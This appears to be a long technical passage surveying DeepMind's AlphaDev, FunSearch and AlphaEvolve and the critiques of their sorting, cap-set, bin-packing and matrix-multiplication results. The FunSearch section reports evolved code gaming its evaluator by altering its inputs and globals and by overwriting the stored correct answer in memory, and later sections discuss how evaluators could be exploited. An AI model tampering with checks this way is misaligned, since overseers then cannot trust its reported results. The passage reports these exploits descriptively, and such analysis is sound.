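Each reward was based on 1,000 measurements of running time, spread over ten machines during training. In each measurement, a machine sorted 10,000 random inputs while a counter in the processor recorded the time. AlphaDev's score was the fifth percentile of these times, near the fast end. Mankowitz and colleagues chose it because most interference, such as other programs using the same machine, only makes a program slower. They used 100 machines for the final comparisons. The network also learned to predict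 running times, so the system had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

### The missing copy

The usual branchless program for three numbers, A, B and C, has three compare-and-swap steps. The first puts B and C in order. Here are the other two steps for two inputs that already have B ≤ C, with registers p, q, r and s:

```
                                 A=1, B=2, C=3    A=3, B=1, C=2
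start: p = A, q = B, r = C       p=1, q=2, r=3    p=3, q=1, r=2
s = p                            s=1              s=3
if r < p: s = r, then r = p      no change        s=2, r=3
p = s                            p=1              p=2      <- omitted
if s < q: s = q; else p = q      s=2              p=1
output: p, s, r                  1, 2, 3          1, 2, 3
```

AlphaDev's version leaves out the marked copy, which puts the smaller of A and C into p. If that number is at least B, the last step overwrites p anyway. If it is less than B, it can't be C, because B ≤ C. So it must be A, which p already holds.

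The shorter code works only if the first step has put B and C in order. With A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, it would return 3, 2, 3 and lose the 1, while the original would return 1, 2, 3. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023) shows the redundant instruction in a full listing and explains that the shortened code is a building block, not a complete sorting program.

Mankowitz and colleagues call this saving the swap move. A similar saving, the copy move, applies to four values inside a sort of eight numbers. It replaces max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)), which is safe because earlier steps guarantee that D is at least min(A, C). Ullrich and Hack note that standard compiler optimisations can't remove the unneeded copy in the three-number sort, because they don't use such relations between minimums and maximums.

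### What AlphaDev found

These are the shortest programs that AlphaDev found and the human-designed ones that Mankowitz and colleagues compared them with:

| Task | AlphaDev, instructions | Human benchmark, instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 |
| Sort up to 3 | 21 | 33 |
| Sort up to 4 | 37 | 66 |
| Sort up to 5 | 63 | 115 |

When AlphaDev optimised the variable sorts for time, the resulting programs took about 4% to 6% less time than the human benchmarks, a smaller saving than the last three rows might suggest. The program for up to four numbers had a new structure. The benchmark checks the length of the list and calls a separate sorting network for each length. AlphaDev's program sorts the first three numbers of any list longer than two, then inserts the fourth, if there is one, into the sorted three.

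For a programming competition problem, AlphaDev replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions. Its program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but took 12% less time. AlphaDev also made a routine that decodes integers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format about three times as fast for single values. The correctness test for that routine used 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, so it was not exhaustive.

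Hashing is even harder to check exactly. A hash function turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that a program uses to find the associated data. It should give different keys different numbers as far as possible, but no practical set of tests can establish this for all keys. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) reported a function that was 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*. Google released it in Abseil, its open-source C++ library.

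On the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter who had reviewed the work said that the new hash function replaced two multiplications with one multiplication and a rotation. It "almost passed" a standard suite of hash tests, and the team judged it good enough to try in production. Another commenter objected that such suites catch only the most common weaknesses, so a search trained on them may just learn to pass them. The objection doesn't apply to the fixed sorts, whose tests covered every case.

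### The 70% figure

DeepMind translated its sorts for three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the standard C++ library of the LLVM compiler project. The project accepted them on 8 April 2022 (Klauser, 2022, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*). Mankowitz and colleagues later reported improvements of up to 70% for lists of five numbers and roughly 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000.

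The gains for short lists were large on every processor they tested. Sorting five numbers took 59% to 79% less time, depending on the processor and the type of number. For long lists the results were mixed. The supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues gives these changes in time for 262,144 numbers:

| Processor | 32-bit integers | 64-bit integers | Floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | −1.0% | −1.3% | +1.2% |
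| ARMv8 | −1.7% | −0.5% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | no clear change | −2.8% | −0.8% |

The 1.7% figure matches one cell of this table, and floating-point sorting on the Intel chip became slightly slower.

Most of the speedup for short lists came from removing the branches in the old library code. For example, AlphaDev saved no instructions in the sort for four numbers, and DeepMind gave the library an ordinary sorting network with five compare-and-swap steps, but sorting four numbers still took 57% to 75% less time than before. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the swap move for the improvements, but the swap move can't explain the speedup for four numbers.

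In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015), Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already used branchless networks to sort the short lists inside Quicksort, a standard method for sorting long lists, and measured significant speedups. They found that the benefit came from conditional moves and from the processor's ability to run several instructions at once, not from doing fewer comparisons.

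### Was it a discovery?

Mankowitz and Michi compared the swap and copy moves to AlphaGo's Move 37. A critic on Hacker News replied that DeepMind had discovered no new algorithm. The critic argued that AlphaDev had saved one move instruction in an insertion sort written out for three numbers, and that the 70% speedup came from the library's lack of a branchless version. The critic objected only to how DeepMind described the research. Another commenter answered that the contribution was finding the improvement automatically, since the same method might improve many other routines.

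The critic was right about the main source of the 70%. The comparison with insertion sort is also fair, because once B and C are in order, the remaining steps insert A. But this similarity doesn't show that anyone had already written the 17-instruction program. The reviewer in the same discussion said the system hadn't found completely new approaches but called it a "great incremental change".

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force proof that no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri's *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) gave two apparent counterexamples. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches, and looks up each number's destination in a small table. Neri later added that the second works only for non-negative numbers. Both programs use instructions outside the branchless set of moves,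 comparisons and conditional moves. Ullrich and Hack confirmed that 17 is the minimum within that set.

Ullrich and Hack also proved that 28 instructions is the minimum for four numbers, so AlphaDev couldn't have improved on the human program there. They tested candidates only on inputs without repeated numbers, so they could have accepted a program that fails on ties. This doesn't affect their lower bounds, because every correct program must pass this weaker test.

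### Cheaper searches and faster programs

Ullrich and Hack found their programs by enumeration. Their method extends partial programs one instruction at a time, merges those that behave identically, and drops those that have made little progress toward sorting the test inputs. On an ordinary notebook computer, the fastest version took 97 milliseconds to find a program that sorts three numbers, 2.4 seconds for four and 11 minutes for five. They report that AlphaDev, running on Google's specialised chips, took 6 minutes, 30 minutes and about 17 hours.

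The comparison favours a method designed specifically for sorting, after AlphaDev had shown what was possible. None of the general-purpose solvers and planners that Ullrich and Hack tried could find a program that sorts four numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues had also tested a search that makes random changes to a program. It failed when it started from scratch, but it matched AlphaDev on three, four and five numbers, with less computation, when it started from a good sorting network.

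People soon wrote faster programs too. Neri's plain C++ version for three numbers compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but AlphaDev's took 6% to 29% longer across Neri's tests on Intel and AMD processors with two compilers. When Ullrich and Hack timed the programs alone, AlphaDev's was faster than the best of Neri's, but inside Quicksort it was slower. With differences this small, which program is faster depends on the compiler, the processor and the surrounding code.

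Larger gains came from instructions that AlphaDev did not have. Ullrich and Hack found that an ordinary sorting network written with x86 instructions that compute a minimum or maximum directly beat their best conditional-move programs for three, four and five numbers. *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a technical report from the company mimicry, describes a 12-instruction program for four numbers that rearranges them all at once and ran 43% to 69% faster than AlphaDev's on four processors. A similar program for three numbers was faster than AlphaDev's on three of the processors but 9% slower on the fourth. In the same tests, AlphaDev's program for three numbers was on average about five times as fast as the old library code, which supports DeepMind's claim of large gains over that code.

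How much short sorts help a complete sorting routine depends on the routine. Justine wrote one that used AlphaDev's sorts for the shortest lists, and it ran 7% faster on an Intel processor when insertion sort replaced them. By contrast, in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) measured a 1.5-fold speedup over classical Quicksort on already sorted lists of 10,000 numbers.

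### The code in the library

AlphaDev's code has stayed in libc++. Nikolas Klauser, who committed the original patch, simplified the surrounding code in August 2024 but kept the branchless versions, according to LLVM's change log. In a version of the LLVM source file from after January 2025, the swap move appears once in the sort for three numbers and three times in the sort for five. The sort for four is still an ordinary network. The library uses these versions only for built-in number types in plain ascending or descending order, and still uses code with branches for everything else, including text and custom orderings.

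## FunSearch: programs that build large cap sets

FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in December 2023, searches for programs mainly because of what they build, whereas AlphaDev searched for programs that people would use. In FunSearch's best-known result, a program builds a cap set, a set of points with no three on a line, and its score is the number of points in the set. FunSearch was the first of DeepMind's four systems to use a language model to propose candidates.

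### One function in a fixed skeleton

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, divide each program into a part that people write and a part that evolves. The human part, called the skeleton, is a greedy algorithm, which adds one point at a time and never removes any. The evolving part is a function called `priority`, which takes a point and returns a number. In outline, the program for cap sets is:

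```
compute priority(point, n) for every point in n dimensions
start with an empty set
while any point is still allowed:
    add the allowed point with the highest priority
    for each earlier member of the set, rule out the point
        that completes a line with it and the new point
return the set (its size is the score)
```

The first `priority` function returns 0 for every point, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking points in dictionary order. On the nine-point grid this gives the four-point cap set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), which is as large as possible. In n dimensions the same function selects the 2ⁿ points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Any point with a 2 in it completes a line with two of these points, one found by changing all its 2s to 0s and the other by changing them all to 1s. In eight dimensions this gives 256 points, compared with 496 in the best earlier construction.

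A poor `priority` function produces a small cap set but never an invalid one, because the skeleton rules out every point that would complete a line. The exact check is therefore part of the construction, and the language model only has to suggest a good order.

In each round, the system builds a prompt from two earlier functions. It sorts them by score, renames them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds the header of an empty function, `priority_v2`, which the language model then writes. DeepMind used Codey, a code model from Google's PaLM 2 family.

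An evaluator runs the new function inside the skeleton, in a sandbox that blocks internet access. For cap sets, it allows 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory. It discards any program that crashes, exceeds these limits or returns an invalid result, and any function that calls one of the older versions from its prompt. The rest join the population with their scores.

The population consists of ten islands that evolve separately. Within an island, the system is more likely to choose programs with high scores and, among programs with the same scores, shorter ones. Every four hours it erases the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

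The sandbox did not prevent every exploit. Novikov told Dharna and colleagues that some functions changed their own inputs or the program's global variables, and others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. In a task where the evaluator compared the output with a stored correct answer, FunSearch found that answer in memory and changed it to make it easier to match. Such exploits could waste a search for cap sets, but a false record would not last, because anyone can check the final list of points.

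### 512 points in eight dimensions

FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. Only four of 140 runs reached 512. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) reports that 512 was still the largest known size in eight dimensions in November 2026.

Eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025), a paper on a later system, puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10⁷⁷⁹. A search through short programs considers only sets with some regularity, which rules out nearly all of these choices. This helps only if some of the best sets are regular, and Novikov said the team did not know beforehand whether they would be.

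The regularity was easy to see when the researchers listed the 512 points in the order the greedy algorithm had added them. The first 128 points had no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero coordinates, and the last 128 had five.

There are 256 points without zeros, so the set contains half of them, and the researchers found a clue to which half in the code. With the coordinates numbered from 0 to 7, the priority depends heavily on whether coordinate 1 equals coordinate 7, 2 equals 6, and 3 equals 5. A point without zeros is in the set exactly when at least two of these three equalities hold. The researchers worked out similar rules for the remaining points and wrote a function that lists all 512 directly, without a greedy algorithm.

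Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that their description of the 512-point set resembled that of the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions, which has 112 points. They suggested studying whether such constructions extend to higher dimensions. Holden has since derived the 512-point set from the Hill cap by replacing two of its six coordinates with four new ones. Sixteen points of the Hill cap have zeros in both of the old coordinates, and each becomes eight points. The other 96 form 48 pairs that differ only in the signs of those two coordinates, and each pair also becomes eight points, for a total of 16 × 8 + 48 × 8 = 512.

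Holden proved that this step turns any cap set with the required symmetry into a larger one, and checked all 6,561 points to confirm that the result is FunSearch's set in different coordinates. Applying the step to a known 236-point set in seven dimensions gives a 1,104-point set in nine dimensions. The previous record in nine dimensions was 1,082, which FunSearch had matched. Two of the new set's three layers are copies of the 512-point set.

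### A better growth rate

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set in the combined dimensions, so the sizes multiply. The maximum size therefore grows roughly like cⁿ for some constant c, and a cap set of s points in d dimensions implies that c is at least s^(1/d). The 512-point set gives 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181. This is lower than the Hill cap's 112^(1/6) ≈ 2.196, so FunSearch's record in eight dimensions did not improve the lower bound on c.

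The better growth rate came from searching for other objects, called admissible sets. These are lists of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 that satisfy two conditions:

- For any two different vectors x and y, some position has a zero in x and a nonzero entry in y.
- For any three different vectors, the entries in some position are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in any order.

An admissible set specifies how to combine small cap sets into cap sets of ever higher dimension, so one finite list is enough to prove a bound on c. FunSearch looked for lists in which every vector has the same length and the same number of nonzero entries. Under the first condition for admissibility, no two of these vectors can have zeros in exactly the same positions, so a list of vectors of length 12 with 7 nonzero entries can contain at most 792 vectors.

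After FunSearch found a full list of 792 vectors, the researchers wanted a more readable version of its program so they could understand how it worked. They ran the search again with a small penalty for high-priority vectors that the skeleton had to reject. The resulting function used each position's number only to compute its remainder after division by 4, so positions 0, 4 and 8 played the same role, and rotating their entries did not change a vector's priority. The other positions formed three similar groups.

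The researchers checked that the whole list had this symmetry and then wrote a new skeleton that builds only symmetric lists. In such a list, each group of three positions follows one of seven patterns, counting rotations as the same pattern. For length 24, this reduces the number of possible vectors from 3²⁴, about 282 billion, to 7⁸, about 5.8 million.

With the new skeleton, FunSearch found a full list of 3,003 vectors of length 15, which gives a lower bound of 2.2194, and then a partial list of 237,984 vectors of length 24, which gives 2.2202. The best earlier lower bound was 2.2180. In 1,000 dimensions, raising the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 multiplies the guaranteed size by about 2.7. The true constant could still be much higher, since the best upper bound is about 2.755.

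The lists of length 12 also give some evidence that program search tends to find structured solutions. Three of five runs with the original skeleton found a full list, and all three lists were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of full lists are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried a modern SAT solver, running 1,024 copies for at least 50 hours each. It solved only the smallest case they tested, length 9. It solved cases up to length 11 when given extra constraints that a mathematician had devised by hand.

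Mathematicians soon improved on FunSearch's bound. The survey *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) lists a bound of 2.2208, by Naslund. The following year, *X-evolve* used a language model to reach 2.2203, which was below Naslund's human result. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved a bound of 2.2292 with a new theoretical construction and a finite computer calculation. Lu's improvement on FunSearch's bound is about four times as large as FunSearch's improvement on the previous one.

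### What the search needed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested which components mattered by removing them one at a time and running each version five times to search for the list of 3,003 vectors. The full system found a full list in two runs. It found one in only one run when each prompt contained one earlier function instead of two, and with a single island it found large lists but never a full one. The results were much worse without the skeleton, when the model had to write code that output the vectors in order, and without evolution, when every prompt contained only the starting function.

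The language model mattered too. StarCoder, a free model with 15 billion parameters, never found the full list, though its lists were large enough to beat the old bound on c. The researchers also tried replacing the model with random edits to the code, which they designed with FunSearch's best programs in mind. After more than 50 million programs, the lists from these runs were still at least 240 vectors short. The runs nevertheless did better than the researchers had expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the evolutionary loop contributed a lot to the results. Novikov likewise said that the models of the time had no advanced knowledge of the problem and that the creativity came from "hill climbing in the code space".

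Finding the full list took about two million programs. The researchers estimate that repeating such a run with StarCoder would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who worked on FunSearch, later helped build a version for other mathematicians. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this version on the eight-dimensional cap set problem, using seven language models with eight short runs each. The largest cap set found had 448 points, although some of the models could have seen the published 512-point program in training. Expensive models were not reliably better than cheap ones. One run with 50 times the budget reached only 370 points, so the researchers recommend many short runs over a few long ones.

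They found that the choice of skeleton could greatly change the results. One test problem was to place as many points as possible on a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. A skeleton that added points in order of priority worked fairly well. Another started with a full grid and removed points in order of priority. Although this is mathematically the same problem, the evolved functions did worse on average than removing points at random. On a 64 × 64 grid, a skeleton that required symmetry raised the best result from 86 points to 96. The plain skeleton could also reach 96, but only with more computing.

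The skeleton's success is also hard to explain. It fixes the priority of every point before choosing any, which Ellenberg and colleagues compare to a chess engine that ranks all possible moves before the game begins. But when they let the evolved function see the points already on the grid, the results got worse. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried the same change for cap sets, also without success.

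Omar Fawzi, another member of the original team, calls the choice of a good skeleton "crucial" in his talk slides, *FunSearch* (2026). In the work on the growth rate, people chose the greedy algorithm, decided to search for admissible sets, and recognised the symmetry that made the longest lists manageable. FunSearch supplied the priority functions, including the one that revealed the symmetry.

### Bin packing on sample lists

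Romera-Paredes and colleagues applied the same loop to online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. Two simple, standard rules are first fit, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which puts it in the bin where it will leave the least space. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each bin a priority for the current item, and the skeleton put the item in the bin with the highest priority.

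The skeleton guarantees a valid packing, and the evaluator counts the bins correctly. But the researchers wanted a rule for packing future items, and the score measured only the rule's average performance on a few sample lists.

The researchers evolved rules for two kinds of list. In the first, item sizes were spread evenly between 20 and 100, and each bin held 150. In the second, sizes followed a Weibull distribution, clustering around middling values, and each bin held 100. They tested the rules on separate lists from the same distributions, which can show whether a rule works beyond its training lists but not whether it works on other kinds of list.

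On these distributions the gains were large. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin:

| Item sizes | Items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Even spread | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
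| Even spread | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Even spread | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 1,000 | 5.14% | 4.63% | 3.66% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.46% | 4.14% | 0.69% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.31% | 4.00% | 0.37% |

FunSearch also succeeded far more reliably here than on cap sets. In Romera-Paredes and colleagues' tests on Weibull lists, all ten runs produced a rule that beat both standard rules.

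The rule evolved for evenly spread item sizes avoids leaving gaps that no item can fill. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 55 units free and another has 90. Best fit puts it in the first bin, leaving 15 units that are wasted because the smallest item is 20. FunSearch's rule puts it in the second bin, leaving 50 units there and keeping the first bin for an item that will nearly fill it.

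This strategy depends on the range of sizes and on having enough items still to come. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found that best fit outperformed this strategy on lists of fewer than 90 items.

### Other kinds of list

Sim and colleagues then compared five evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, with five standard rules on 6,064 lists from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall and had the best average on ten collections. FunSearch's main rule for the even spread came second overall and was close to best fit on most collections. Its Weibull rule came last on all 12, including one with a different Weibull distribution. On average, the Weibull rule used 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, while best fit used about 6% more.

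In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) described the program as "automatically tailored" to the data. These results are consistent with that description, since the program worked very well on data of the right kind. But Fawzi and Romera Paredes also said that FunSearch had discovered more effective algorithms for bin packing, which is not true of the Weibull rule in general. Nothing in the sample lists favored a rule that would also work elsewhere.

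The comparison with first fit and best fit was also fairly easy, because those rules don't use the distribution of sizes, while FunSearch could adapt to it. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on either distribution, so there were no specialised rules to compete with.

Herrmann and Pallez also question how much people can learn from the evolved code. The rule for the even spread is a list of if-statements whose behavior is fairly easy to work out. The Weibull rule adds up several fractions and then subtracts each bin's score from that of the next bin in the list. To understand it, they had to compare its choices with those of a simpler rule, item by item. They concluded that it usually fills a bin exactly if it can. Otherwise it uses the emptiest open bin that would have more than about 20 units left, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. If there is no such bin, it opens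 a new one.

From this, Herrmann and Pallez designed a rule with two thresholds, a and b. It puts an item in the tightest bin if at most a units would remain. If no bin fits that closely, it uses only bins that would have at least b units left, and opens a new one when necessary. With the best thresholds for each distribution, their rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the even spread and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull lists. Finding the thresholds took minutes on a laptop. They need adjusting for each distribution, so the rule with fixed thresholds is specialized too. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them.

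## AlphaEvolve: from matrix products to Google's own code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, changes whole programs, whereas FunSearch changed one short function inside a skeleton that people had written. People have used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and for Google's own software and chips, where a flawed candidate that scored well could end up in daily use.

### Whole programs instead of one function

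Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how a user sets up a task. The user writes a working program and puts special comments around the parts that may change. Everything else stays fixed, including a function called `evaluate` that scores each version. In outline:

```python
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def build_solution(seed):       # the language models may rewrite this
    ...
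# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def evaluate():                 # they may not edit this
    solution = build_solution(seed=0)
    ...
    return {"quality": ..., "speed": ...}
```

The first version can be very crude, such as a function that always returns the same number, as long as the whole program runs.

The comments stop the models from editing the evaluator, but `evaluate` still has to call the evolved code, and that code could interfere with the evaluator, as some of FunSearch's functions did.

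Each prompt contains a parent program and several others from the system's database, along with their scores and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers. A language model replies with a list of edits, each pairing a passage of the parent's code with its replacement. The models can also write parts of the instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a second database alongside the programs.

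The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas quickly and the slower, stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate fewer but better ones.

AlphaEvolve gives new programs small, easy tests first, and only those that do well go on to harder ones. This saves time, since a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines. The evaluator can also return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helped even when the user cared about only one score. They suggest that programs which excel in different ways give the models more varied examples to work from.

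Some qualities, such as simplicity, are hard to compute. A user can have a separate language model grade programs on these qualities, then discard the programs that fall short. These grades are judgments, so they can't replace an exact check.

The database combines islands with a method inspired by MAP-Elites. Novikov and colleagues list these differences from FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
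|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time per evaluation | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the models | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small, with no gain from larger ones | large, with gains from better ones |
| Scores | one | several |

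The smaller number of samples is what makes the long evaluations affordable. It allows tasks in which each candidate is itself a lengthy search.

### What the components added

Novikov and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated two mathematical searches, running each version three times. One search was for ways to multiply matrices. For that task they tested five reduced versions:

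- Every prompt contained the same initial program, so nothing evolved.
- The prompts contained no background on the problem.
- The instructions in the prompts did not evolve.
- Only one function could change, instead of the whole file.
- A single small language model wrote all the edits.

All five did significantly worse than the full system. The other search was for kissing numbers, which count how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size. The researchers tested only the first two reductions on that search, and both again worsened the results.

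The result for evolution agrees with the same test on FunSearch. It is also consistent with the comparison in *AgentDiscover*, where no search strategy reliably beat a simple one, because building on earlier programs can matter a great deal even if the exact rule for choosing them does not. But both searches produce objects that a computer can check exactly, so the ablations provide little evidence about which components matter when the score is a running time.

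### A search for a search program

AlphaTensor looked for matrix multiplication algorithms directly, by choosing one term at a time. AlphaEvolve instead evolved a program that looks for them.

The initial program used gradient descent, a standard numerical method. It fixed the number of terms, filled their lists with random numbers, and then adjusted all the numbers a little at a time to shrink the difference between the sum of the terms and the multiplication tensor. This method often gets stuck or settles on numbers that almost work.

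The evolved program kept the basic method and added many techniques. It injected random noise into the numbers and the target, and occasionally replaced values with random ones. It penalised large numbers and cyclically loosened and tightened a limit on their size. It also penalised numbers far from an integer or half-integer, increasingly so over the run. The language models reached this version through 15 successive changes.

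The evaluator scored such a program by running it from several random starting points on a selection of matrix sizes. For each size, it recorded the smallest number of terms the program reached and the fraction of runs that reached that number. The fraction gives partial credit to programs that haven't broken the record. A program that matches the old record in half its runs is probably better to build on than one that matches it once in a hundred.

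### Rounding to an exact answer

An evaluator that accepted very small errors would have been easy to exploit, because some tensors can be approximated as closely as anyone likes with fewer terms than they really need. Let x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), and consider

W = x ⊗ x ⊗ y + x ⊗ y ⊗ x + y ⊗ x ⊗ x.

This tensor has rank 3. But two terms come very close to it:

1000 (x + 0.001y) ⊗ (x + 0.001y) ⊗ (x + 0.001y) − 1000 x ⊗ x ⊗ x.

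Expanding the first term gives an x ⊗ x ⊗ x part, which cancels the second term, and parts with a single y, which add up to W. The remaining parts, with two or three y's, change no entry by more than 0.001. Replacing 1000 with a million and 0.001 with a millionth shrinks the error, but no choice of these numbers makes it zero. A search rewarded for small errors could therefore report a record of two terms.

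AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounds every number in the candidate to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking it. In the example, suppose the factor of 1000 belongs to the first list in each term. The first list is then 1000x + y, which rounding leaves alone, but the other two become x. The sum is now

(1000x + y) ⊗ x ⊗ x − 1000 x ⊗ x ⊗ x = y ⊗ x ⊗ x,

which is only one of the three parts of W, so the candidate fails.

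After rounding, the check is exact, because the product of three half-integers is a multiple of 1/8 and computers store such numbers without error unless they are enormous. If the rounded terms add up to the multiplication tensor, the algorithm is proven correct, just as it is when AlphaTensor's game ends with a table of zeros.

Rounding also limits what the search can find, since an algorithm that needs thirds would fail. The researchers asked for near-integer solutions in the prompt so that the search would favor answers that survive rounding. The evolved penalty for numbers far from an integer or half-integer served the same purpose.

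### Fourteen sizes, and one in particular

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes:

| Matrices | School method | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 40 | 33 | 32 |
| 2×4 by 4×7 | 56 | 46 | 45 |
| 2×4 by 4×8 | 64 | 52 | 51 |
| 2×5 by 5×6 | 60 | 48 | 47 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 72 | 56 | 54 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 84 | 66 | 63 |
| 3×4 by 4×8 | 96 | 75 | 74 |
| 3×5 by 5×6 | 90 | 70 | 68 |
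| 3×5 by 5×7 | 105 | 82 | 80 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 64 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 80 | 62 | 61 |
| 4×4 by 4×7 | 112 | 87 | 85 |
| 4×4 by 4×8 | 128 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 120 | 93 | 90 |

For 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices, AlphaEvolve matched the existing records of 23 and 93 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues obtained most of the results from a simple initial program, but for some sizes they got better results by adding their own ideas to it.

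The 4 × 4 result drew the most attention because the record in ordinary arithmetic, 49 multiplications from applying Strassen's algorithm twice, had stood for 56 years. Unlike AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm, AlphaEvolve's works for real and complex matrices, but some of its coefficients are complex numbers.

One objection is that Winograd's much older method also uses 48 multiplications. It rests on the identity

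x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each entry of the product of two 4 × 4 matrices is a sum of four products, so computing it uses the identity twice. Apart from the corrections, this takes 2 multiplications for each of the 16 entries, or 32. The corrections x₁x₂ depend only on the row of the first matrix, so all the entries in that row of the answer can share them, and the four rows take 8 multiplications. The corrections y₁y₂ likewise take 8 for the four columns. The total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48.

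But expanding the right-hand side gives y₂x₂ where the left has x₂y₂, so the method fails on blocks. In a footnote, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge earlier algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications but exclude them for this reason. AlphaEvolve's algorithm works on blocks and gives an exponent of log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792, compared with about 2.807 for Strassen's.

Another objection is that AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48 multiplications in this setting. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) cites an earlier announcement of a similar result.

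The complex coefficients were a practical drawback because multiplying two complex numbers takes three or four real multiplications, so for real matrices the algorithm could easily add more work than it saved. Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers with a change of basis. They illustrate the idea in reverse by applying a change of basis that contains i, the square root of −1, to Strassen's algorithm. The result appears to need complex numbers, even though Strassen's original uses only real ones. For AlphaEvolve's algorithm, they found a change of basis that makes every coefficient rational. The new version still uses 48 multiplications and works in any arithmetic where division by 2 is possible, which excludes arithmetic modulo 2.

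They did the same for the 63-multiplication algorithm for 3×4 by 4×7 matrices. The only other size in the table for which AlphaEvolve used complex numbers was 4×4 by 4×8. That product is two 4×4 products side by side, so its old record of 98 and its new one of 96 are twice the 4×4 records, and the rational 4×4 algorithm covers it too.

The evaluator had counted only multiplications, so it didn't discourage complex coefficients or extra additions. The additions are the larger problem for speed. When Dumas and colleagues count every operation and apply the rational algorithm down to single numbers, it takes about 10.84 n^2.792 operations. Strassen's algorithm, with its 18 additions and subtractions, takes about 7 n^2.807 by the same count, so the new algorithm uses fewer operations only when n is in the trillions. Dumas and colleagues also give a version that reduces the 10.84 to 7 by working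 in a different basis. If the algorithm is applied only once, to large blocks, the additions take relatively little time, but the saving is then at most one multiplication in 49, or about 2%.

*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version of the algorithm that has less rounding error and still uses 48 multiplications.

### The records in late 2026

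Searches without a language model have since improved the records for many sizes. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) covers all 680 combinations of dimensions from 2 to 16 and improves on an earlier catalogue for 207 of them. The search uses flips, along with moves that change the matrices' dimensions and a better way of combining two algorithms. Normally, combining a 20-multiplication algorithm with a 14-multiplication one gives an algorithm with 20 × 14 = 280 multiplications. In one of Perminov's examples, eight of the 20 terms form four pairs that share a factor. Each pair can use one larger algorithm with 26 multiplications instead of two copies of the 14-multiplication one. This saves 2 multiplications per pair, which reduces the total to 272.

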